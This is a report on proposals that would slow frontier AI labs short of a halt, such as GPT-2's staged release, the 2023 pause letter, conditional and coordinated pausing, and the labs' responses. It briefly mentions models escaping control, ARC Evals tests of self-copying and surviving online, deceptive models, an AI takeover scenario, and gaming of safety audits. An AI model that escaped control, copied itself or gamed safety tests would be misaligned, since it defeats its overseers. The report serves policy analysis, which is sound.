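# Proposals between racing ahead and halting AI development, and how the labs have answered them

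## The question put to critics, and the kinds of answer short of a halt

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Some of their senior researchers think that future models could escape human control and cause human extinction. The labs' plans for preventing this rely heavily on alignment, the field of research that tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend. Critics think these plans are not good enough, and some want all work on more capable models to stop. Others, including a growing number of people inside the labs, have proposed conditions, delays, budgets and outside checks that would slow or constrain a lab without closing it. Such proposals go back at least to 2018, and by the end of 2026 chief executives were making them too.

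In this dispute, racing means building a more capable model about as fast as money, chips and staff allow, because rivals are doing the same. Developers may do this reluctantly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said colleagues there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

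Halting means that nobody trains more capable models, either for good or until someone can show how to do it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill in the US Congress to ban "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants a full stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the labs to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing down would not solve the driver's problem. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organisation that produces a podcast on AI risk, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could keep using today's chatbots.

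### Why a lab asks for an alternative

When critics attack a lab's alignment plan, its defenders often reply by asking what the critics would do instead. People at Anthropic have asked at least two versions of this question.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, asked readers of the forum LessWrong for "pretty much anything people think Anthropic should be doing differently" in *evhub's Shortform*. He added that people were welcome to tell Anthropic to shut down, but that he had heard this before and would not find it very useful. Most replies asked for less than a shutdown. Readers wanted Anthropic to clarify what it had promised about not pushing the state of the art, give outside testers more access, or lag a little behind its competitors.

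Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls a more sceptical version of the question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people called for a pause in 2023, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that he saw no good answer at the time.

The reply has some logical force, because showing that a plan is bad does not show that the lab has a better one available. By September 2026 hardly anyone disputed that the plan was bad. Hubinger himself said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, as Nolan reported. But the question assumes that building the next model is the default and that the critic must improve on it. A critic who thinks nobody should build it has already given an alternative. The lab's objection is that this alternative would not work, which rests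 on four premises.

The first premise is that rivals will continue. Nolan also reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The premise is plausible if a single lab stops alone, but it applies much less to a rule that binds every lab at once. It also leaves out the possibility that rivals are moving fast partly in response to the lab itself.

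The next answer is that a lab that stops loses its influence over how other labs build. Amodei calls his version of this the "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company gets others to copy its practices. His evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) comes from recruiting. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and no outsider has checked it. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, but he says a company that is not leading can still have a weaker effect.

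The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more guarded case when he moved to Anthropic from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* argues that labs are unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Carlsmith feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but says he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does net good. That is hard to be sure of, since nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic never existed.

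The influence argument depends on several conditions, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it gets to very powerful AI first and at 20% if a rival does. Staying in the race cuts the risk by ten percentage points only if the lab's presence decides who comes first, the rival does not build a dangerous model a few months later anyway, and the extra competitor does not raise both figures by making everyone hurry.

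The third premise is that safety research needs advanced models. Amodei says that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI. Yet both men now favour a slower pace. Amodei's reason is that current models have become "an almost endless gold mine" for alignment research, so a year or two of extra time would now be useful. The premise that was used against a pause in 2023 therefore supports a delay in 2026. Anyone who still uses it to argue for speed needs to say which model would be advanced enough to stop and study, because otherwise the argument would justify continuing at every level of capability,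 including one that proves fatal.

The last premise is that the benefits are large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A delay would be a real loss for people in that position, but a wait of a few weeks would harm them far less than an indefinite halt. 80,000 Hours adds that existing models could still transform science, medicine and the economy, so some of the benefit does not depend on building new ones.

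Together, the premises make a decent case against one lab stopping alone and permanently, but a much weaker case against all labs slowing down or one lab accepting a modest delay.

### Why neither lab wants to slow first

Two labs may fail to slow down even if both want to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard idea from game theory, as does *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND.

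Suppose two labs, A and B, can each slow down or race. Each lab that slows makes the world safer, which is worth 2 points to both labs, even if one keeps racing. If only one lab slows, the other gains 3 points by taking the lead in customers, investors and staff, and the lab that slowed loses 3. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
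| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B slows, A gets 5 points by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. So both race and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed.

If *s* is the safety gain from one lab's slowing and *c* is the value of the lead, slowing is A's better choice only when *s* is greater than *c*, whatever B does. The choice therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead at stake, which AI that does AI research may increase. If OpenAI paused for a month today, 80,000 Hours says, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor had AI that could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause might give it several months of progress. In Amodei's Race to the Top, by contrast,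 the lab that slows loses less if customers and recruits reward caution.

The table may also describe the wrong game. Suppose slowing makes nobody safer unless both labs do it, and a joint slowdown is worth 8 points to each. Now A prefers to slow if B slows (8 against 3) and to race if B races (0 against −3). Two labs in this position would slow without being forced if each had good evidence that the other was slowing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. Such calls do not reveal which game the labs are in, because a lab in either one would call for everybody to slow down together.

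Two labs making a single choice is a simplification. In reality there are more than two labs, they choose again every few months, and they can watch one another, which makes cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others. Some of the labs are in China, and people also disagree about whether slowing the leading American labs would give China the lead.

### Five answers, and what each one touches

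Several of the answers depend on a distinction between release and internal use. Release means making a model available outside the lab, to everyone or only to selected customers. Internal use means running it inside the lab before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A lab can keep a model from the public for months while that model writes code for its successor. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same.

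Compute is the computing capacity a lab uses to train, test, run and study models. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule takes effect. One example is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

The main answers short of a halt are these:

- A conditional pause commits a lab to stop training or deploying a model that crosses a capability threshold before the stated safeguards exist.
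- Staying behind the frontier means that a lab does not build, or does not release, a model more capable than the best one already available.
- Delayed deployment holds a finished model back for a time, from release or from internal use, so that people can test it and prepare for it.
- A safety share reserves a fixed fraction of a lab's compute or research budget for safety work.
- An external veto gives someone outside the lab's management the power to block training, internal use or release.

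A lab could adopt several of these together, and some accomplish little on their own. A veto over release, for example, does not restrict internal use of a model.

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean any intervention that delays the arrival of AI with a given capability. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), he offers four questions for comparing pacing proposals.

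Lifland first asks whether a proposal is conditional. A cap that held compute for AI research at 10% throughout the period of rapid progress would be unconditional. A rule that takes effect only after a bad risk assessment is conditional, so it might bind only some companies, and which ones could change from week to week. Lifland treats this as a spectrum, with ad hoc adjustments in the middle.

He then asks what safeguards the proposal requires. His example is a ban on "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers that people cannot read as text.

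The third question is which inputs to AI research, above all compute, the proposal restricts. Lifland argues that even a proposal built around safeguards needs such a restriction in reserve, because there has to be a consequence when a company fails to put the safeguards in place. The consequence is usually a stop to large training runs.

Last, he asks what outsiders must verify. For nearly every proposal, his answer is how much compute a company has and how the company uses it, since the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. He favours regular, audited disclosure of how companies allocate their compute. He says his overall confidence is medium.

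Put to the five answers, his questions bring out some large differences.

| Proposal | Is it conditional? | Safeguards it requires | Inputs it restricts | What outsiders must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Yes, on a capability threshold | Those the rule names in advance | Training runs, once the rule takes effect | Test results, and that no hidden training continues |
| Staying behind the frontier | Yes, on what rivals have made available | None in itself | Training, if the limit covers building as well as release | The ability of the lab's unreleased models |
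| Delayed deployment | Either | Usually testing during the wait | None, if internal use continues | What the model does inside the lab |
| Safety share | Usually not | Safety research, of whatever kind the lab chooses | Compute left over for other work | Which work counts as safety |
| External veto | Yes, on an outsider's judgement | Whatever the outsider demands | Whatever the veto covers | That the outsider sees every model |

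### How far a lab's response goes

Labs' responses to these proposals range from silence to action that requires sacrifice. The word "support" covers too many of these responses to be useful, so this report sorts them into six grades.

A lab has *ignored* a proposal if it has made no public response. It has *rejected* the proposal *with reasons* if it says no and explains why, as Amodei did in November 2026 when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It has *endorsed* the proposal *in words* if its leaders speak in favour and nothing else changes. Taken by itself, Sam Altman's remark to reporters, quoted by Axios, that pacing AI "is in everyone's interest" is an endorsement in words.

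The next grade is *adopted as a rule it can revoke*, where the lab writes the proposal into its own policy but keeps the power to change it. 80,000 Hours observes that each company sets its own limits, assesses its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

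When a lab gives up time, money or position to act on a proposal, that is better evidence of its intent than a policy document. OpenAI did this in 2026 when it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Such an act doesn't commit any lab to doing the same again, or guarantee what follows. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

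At the top of the scale, a lab has *accepted a proposal as binding from outside* when a law or an enforceable contract lets someone outside the lab hold it to the proposal. Asking for such a law does not qualify. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's November outline would give government the authority to block models that fail safety tests. Until a legislature passes such a law, that part of his plan remains an endorsement in words.

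## 2018 to 2024: Staying behind the most advanced model and releasing in stages

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

One of the earliest of these proposals came from a lab, OpenAI, in its April 2018 Charter. The Charter was a short statement of principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of this work would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said the promise would typically apply once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

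This is a larger commitment than staying behind the frontier, because the lab gives up its own attempt and helps a rival with theirs. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the rival shares its values, takes enough care and is likely to succeed, and a lab in a close contest can easily decide that the rival fails one of these conditions. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing. It says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

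OpenAI has not publicly named a project that meets the trigger. The promise still exists on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions from OpenAI before it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, reports that these concessions require the new company to adopt the Charter. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive left the clause out of a newer list of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further. That September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

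### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI first held back a model on safety grounds in February 2019. The language model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. OpenAI released only a much smaller version. Its staff admitted they were not sure this was right and that other researchers could rebuild the model, but they wanted to give the field time to discuss what such models would do.

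In May OpenAI adopted a staged release schedule. It had released a version with 124 million parameters in February, and now released one with 355 million. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model in November. Selected research partners studied the larger versions before their public release. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that staggering the releases left time for risk analysis and let the company use findings from smaller models when deciding about larger ones.

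By November, people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version's. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

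The delay's effect is hard to judge because there was no comparison case. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the model was fairly harmless, that the delay helped people prepare, or that misuse went unseen. Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced", but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each.

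The delay did not stop other people from building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He later decided not to publish it.

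OpenAI also did not slow its own training. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Dario Amodei, then a research leader there, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible and not release them immediately. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, followed in 2020. OpenAI's staged releases limited outside access to its models but not its own internal use of them.

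### What Anthropic published and what people say they heard

Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Many people in the AI safety community came to believe that the company had promised not to advance the frontier, though it had published no such promise.

Anthropic published a narrower position in its March 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It also disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began releasing Claude in 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public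 models had narrowed.

Anthropic probably lost something by holding Claude back, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took a market that Anthropic might have reached first. That loss makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's intent than a statement of views would be, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from caution and how much from an unfinished product. The evidence from 2023 is even weaker. Claude 2, released that July, was clearly less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, but this could be either because Anthropic had decided to stay behind or because it was a smaller lab that could not yet catch up.

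The stronger promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had a similar impression. But Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, said that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy from outside, he never concluded that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. Potential investors seem to have heard something different. An Anthropic fundraising document that leaked in April 2023 predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

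These accounts conflicted in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said that the new models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. Critics on LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its word, or at least of benefiting from an impression it never corrected. Safety-minded engineers and donors had supported the company partly because they thought it was not racing.

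Anthropic's defenders had two replies, which do not fit together very well. One was that Claude 3 had not meaningfully advanced the frontier. Except on a test of difficult science questions, it scored little better than the original GPT-4, and it did worse than a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The other was that there had never been a promise to break, and that Anthropic's actual commitments were in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which allowed it to build more capable models if it met certain safety conditions.

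The published record does not show a broken promise, but it does support the charge of ambiguity. The private conversations cannot settle the matter, because accounts of them conflict and nobody has produced a written version. The word "meaningfully" would have been hard to apply anyway. At least one participant in the argument changed their mind in the weeks after the launch and came to think that Opus had advanced the frontier. A usable rule would have to specify the tests, the rival models and the permitted margin before the launch.

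### The case for staying behind

Supporters of staying behind hope above all to take pressure off rivals. Hao's account of ChatGPT gives some support to the idea that a lab's launch can set off a race, in which case withholding the launch might delay it. After GPT-3, the head of Google's research division, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese companies and investors also began putting large sums into such models only after seeing ChatGPT succeed.

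A lab could stay behind on capability and still set off a race with a good product. ChatGPT alarmed rivals because it was popular, although it was not a great advance on models that OpenAI already offered to programmers. A lab can also put pressure on the leader by following closely, since a leader that is two months ahead has less room for caution than one that is a year ahead.

The other argument for staying behind is that a lab can do most safety research without the best model in the world. It can look for deception, test oversight methods and study internal workings in a model that is a few months old, but it can't study behaviour that appears only in the newest models. Anthropic avoided that limitation in 2022 by building a strong model and not releasing it. A lab gives up sales whether it stays behind or withholds a strong model, and if it withholds one, it still has to manage the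 risks of internal use.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complained that people who feared extinction had treated slowing AI down as unthinkable. She found it odd that her colleagues would attempt to design a safe superintelligence yet dismiss coordination as too ambitious. She pointed out that restraint with technology is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year, and countries have mostly avoided human cloning without a formal agreement. But few of her examples offered their developers income as large and immediate as AI does.

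Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race at all. In one of her games, two players each choose whether to build AI, and building costs 1 unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 units. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 units from the other. The average results are these:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
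| **A refrains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −10, B gets −1 |
| **A builds** | A gets −1, B gets −10 | A gets −6, B gets −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance of disaster, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average. Refraining is therefore better above 45% if the other player refrains, but only above 90% if the other player builds. These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, as Grace stresses. If disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the first threshold would fall to about 8% and the second would not change. A developer who believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction could then want to build if its rival builds and stop if its rival stops.

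She then described a case in which a developer should go slowly even though its rival is racing. In it, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival works only on capabilities, and even if its AI is safe, there is a 5% chance that the rival will waste the opportunity. Half of the developer's safety work carries over to the rival, but a developer that works only on safety is certain to lose the race.

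In Grace's model, putting everything into safety is still the better choice. By a rough calculation, if both developers race, there is about a 14% chance of losing nearly everything, whoever wins. If one of them works only on safety and this halves the risk from the rival's system, that chance falls to about 7%. The rival's poor judgement adds at most 5 points, for a total of no more than about 12%. The result would reverse if the rival ignored the safety work, so it depends heavily on how readily labs adopt one another's methods.

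Grace thought even a short delay might be valuable, because a year gives researchers, governments and the public time to act and to change their minds. She took seriously the objection that safety research may be more productive when more advanced models exist, in which case a lab that can delay only once should wait until then. Critics responding to her essay also worried that chips and computing power would keep improving during a slowdown and allow a larger jump afterwards. Grace guessed that some efforts to slow AI were worth making, and was more confident that people had rejected them without enough thought.

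### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's argument for competing at the frontier is the Race to the Top. Besides an effect on recruiting, Amodei expects other labs to adopt the safety methods that a careful lab publishes, and the public to use that lab's risk analyses to oversee the whole industry. He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Most of these effects seem to depend more on a lab being respected than on it being in the lead. For example, a rival can use a safety technique from the lab in fourth place. Leading helps with recruitment and public attention, and it counters the suspicion that only labs with nothing to lose can be careful. This fits Amodei's concession, in a November 2026 footnote, that a lab behind the leader keeps a weaker form of the effect.

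That concession weakens the case for being first. If a lab keeps some of its influence when it falls behind, the lead is worth having only if the extra influence does more good than the extra speed does harm. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He doesn't estimate the good or the harm, and it is difficult to see how anyone could measure them.

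Grace had already doubted the value of having careful people in charge. If advanced AI will pursue its own goals whatever its makers want, their good intentions make little difference. Her objection is strongest if alignment turns out to be very hard, but a careful lab is worth more if safety mostly depends on patience and good procedures.

### Pausing from behind

A lab that expects to lose the race might do better to stop. "Pause from behind" presents a simple model of this situation, in which two developers race toward a finish line. The first to cross it either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. The longer the leader pauses before crossing, the lower the risk of an AI takeover.

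The trailing developer should pause under four assumptions:

- It cannot catch up at current speeds.
- The leader will not slow down enough of its own accord to let it catch up.
- It would rather live in a world that the leader controls than die in a takeover.
- There is no prize for coming second.

The leader then has a reason to pause too, as long as it would notice the other developer resuming and could still win if that happened.

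Suppose the trailing developer values its own safe victory at 100, a safe victory by the leader at 60 and a takeover at 0. Whoever wins, the risk of takeover is 20% if the leader keeps going and 10% if the leader pauses. If the trailing developer keeps racing, it is certain to lose, and its expected value is 80% of 60, or 48. If it pauses, suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader pauses in response. Its expected value is then the average of 48 and 54 (90% of 60), which is 51. Pausing is better by 3 points, even though the developer cares only about its own payoff.

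This result fails most easily when the first assumption is relaxed. Let *w* be the trailing developer's chance of winning if it keeps racing. Racing is then worth 48 + 32*w*, because the developer's own victory is worth 40 points more than the leader's and has an 80% chance of being safe. Pausing is still worth 51, so racing is the better choice once *w* rises above about 9%. A prize for second place has a similar effect, and in this example a prize worth 4 points would be enough.

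The first assumption is unsafe, as Anthropic's own history shows. Its best model was well behind GPT-4 in July 2023, but eight months later it claimed the lead. With more than two labs, all the trailing ones would have to pause, or the leader would still have a competitor to worry about. The model's author abandoned most of it in May 2026, having come to think that AI progress might be too uneven for the scenario to play out and that a short pause would not be nearly enough to solve alignment.

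A trailing developer with no chance of winning loses nothing by pausing, and it hopes the leader will slow down in response. But the leader was probably not hurrying because of that developer, so it has little reason to slow down. If the chance that the leader slows down falls from 50% to 10%, even a 2% chance of catching up is enough to make racing the better choice.

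## 2023: The six-month pause letter and the conditional pause

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Labs could keep running existing models and continue other AI research.

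The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The news site The Decoder reported that signatories from inside the industry included three researchers at Google's DeepMind and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI. The institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute, and said that this point had come.

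The letter did not set a precise ceiling on how powerful a model could be. The Future of Life Institute's staff suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a model's power be measured by the amount of computation used to train it. They admitted that the regulators, audits and tracking of computing power they wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped a pause would create the political will for them. The proposal had a start date but no clear condition for ending the pause, so the labs would have had to argue about what to do if the six months ran out before the safety rules were ready.

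A ceiling at GPT-4 would also have stopped OpenAI while letting its rivals catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for them to do so. This was more plausible for other countries than for American labs that were a few months behind.

OpenAI turned the proposal down. Speaking at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, Sam Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter but that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Newsio, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders*, 2023). He said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023) and did not expect to start "for some time" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*). He also complained that the letter ignored safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. OpenAI was for the moment doing roughly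 what the Future of Life Institute wanted, but it had not promised to continue and nobody outside could check.

In May, Altman signed a different statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not commit its signatories to any action. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. By this report's grades, OpenAI had rejected the pause with reasons and endorsed the worry behind it in words. No frontier lab announced that it was pausing because of the pause letter.

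### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Critics of the letter worried, as Grace's critics had, that chips would improve during a pause and progress would jump when it ended. People call this an overhang. Sudden progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to notice that a model is misbehaving and correct it.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. A critic of pauses pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, but only about 15% more after a six-month pause. Hardware improvements alone are therefore a serious objection to a long pause but a weak one to the pause in the letter. Labs could also increase the overhang by saving up money and chips during a pause.

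AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says the objection holds only if the restriction ends suddenly or labs find a way round it, and if the labs can then catch up with where they would have been.

The catching-up condition involves a trade-off, because a larger jump after the pause means a shorter lasting delay. Suppose labs pause for six months and then recover a share *f* of the lost progress in a burst. The jump is worth 6*f* months of progress, and the lasting delay is 6(1 − *f*) months. If *f* is 0, progress resumes at the old rate without a jump. If *f* is one half, the jump and the delay are three months each. If *f* is 1, the labs end up where they would have been without the pause, so a critic who fears a full-sized jump also has to think that the pause would cause no lasting delay.

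AI Impacts does not know the true value, but gives reasons to think that a lab would only partly catch up after a pause. A lab learns from each large training run how to do the next one, so it would struggle to skip a model size. New models also bring in revenue, investors and staff, and some speed up research. A lab that pauses misses some of these benefits.

Policymakers have more control over how suddenly a pause ends. A ban with an expiry date encourages a jump on the day it expires, and a court or a new government could also end it abruptly. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests that each large training run must pass. A jump just below the level at which models become very dangerous would still lose time when AI Impacts thinks it is most valuable.

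### Waiting for a dangerous test result

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on catastrophic risks, hosted a week of essays about pausing AI. In one, a safety researcher at an AI lab argued for a conditional pause that would start when a model failed a standard safety test and end only when the lab showed it had dealt with the risk.

The researcher's example came from ARC Evals (now METR), which was testing whether models could copy themselves and survive on the internet without help. A lab might have to stop if its model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability.

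The essay ranked a conditional pause above the other realistic choices. It ranked going at full speed last. Releasing models step by step and fixing harms as they appeared was better, because people could learn from failures before they became catastrophic. A temporary ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 was clearly worse than a conditional pause, and might even be worse than step-by-step release. The researcher thought a permanent worldwide halt, perhaps with one tightly monitored government project, might be the best outcome of all, but set this aside as unrealistic.

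The main reason for preferring the conditional version was that it would start later, when safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause. A later pause might also last longer, because people would have seen more evidence of danger and be more willing to wait. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and because no lab has to give up anything it is already doing.

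The researcher conceded that an unconditional ban is simpler to explain and enforce, harder to game, and less likely to start too late. To keep a conditional pause from starting too late, the researcher proposed a low trigger, such as pausing as soon as a model passes ten of ARC Evals' tasks. That helps only if the tests measure the right abilities, because a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test would not set off even a low trigger.

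David Manheim, who had written an earlier essay in the debate, argued that because international agreements take years to negotiate, governments that wait for a dangerous model before they start may have nothing ready to enforce. This is a good reason to write the rule early, but it does not settle when the rule should first require a developer to stop.

Another contributor opposed all pauses, partly because safety researchers would be stuck with GPT-4 and weaker models, which the contributor thought already behaved well. A conditional pause only partly addresses this objection, because researchers could study the model that triggered the pause but could not test whether their fixes work on the next one.

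### Getting every lab to stop at once

A lab that pauses because of its own test result may fall behind a rival with a similar model. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett proposed that all leading developers pause whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability.

Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
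2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers receive a warning and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer locks the model down, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Others do the same for their own models where necessary.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that caused the pause.

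Developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They cannot restrict a model once anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so participants would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mostly in who has the power to stop and restart work.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who allows work to resume |
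|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests every participant's models | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider the voluntary version the easiest to achieve and the least desirable. They think developers should eventually be legally required to pause, but that a shared auditor comes close to the best balance between being helpful and being achievable soon. An auditor could warn the other labs without them having to discuss their plans with each other.

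An agreement between rival labs to stop developing a product could break competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does something similar in the United States, where courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could make separate promises, work through a third party, consult regulators or seek an exemption.

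Enforcement is also difficult. A lab could break a contract and pay the penalty if a new model were profitable enough. It could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or release a different version from the one that auditors had examined. Outsiders had already tested a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one OpenAI released. To detect a switch, auditors could compare the two versions' answers to secret questions, or computing providers could check a digital fingerprint of the weights.

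Labs might also abuse the pause. A lab that had fallen behind might want to trigger one to catch up, and the leader might trigger one to hold back its rivals. Safety work during a pause can also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did, so Alaga and Schuett would limit the computing power for such work.

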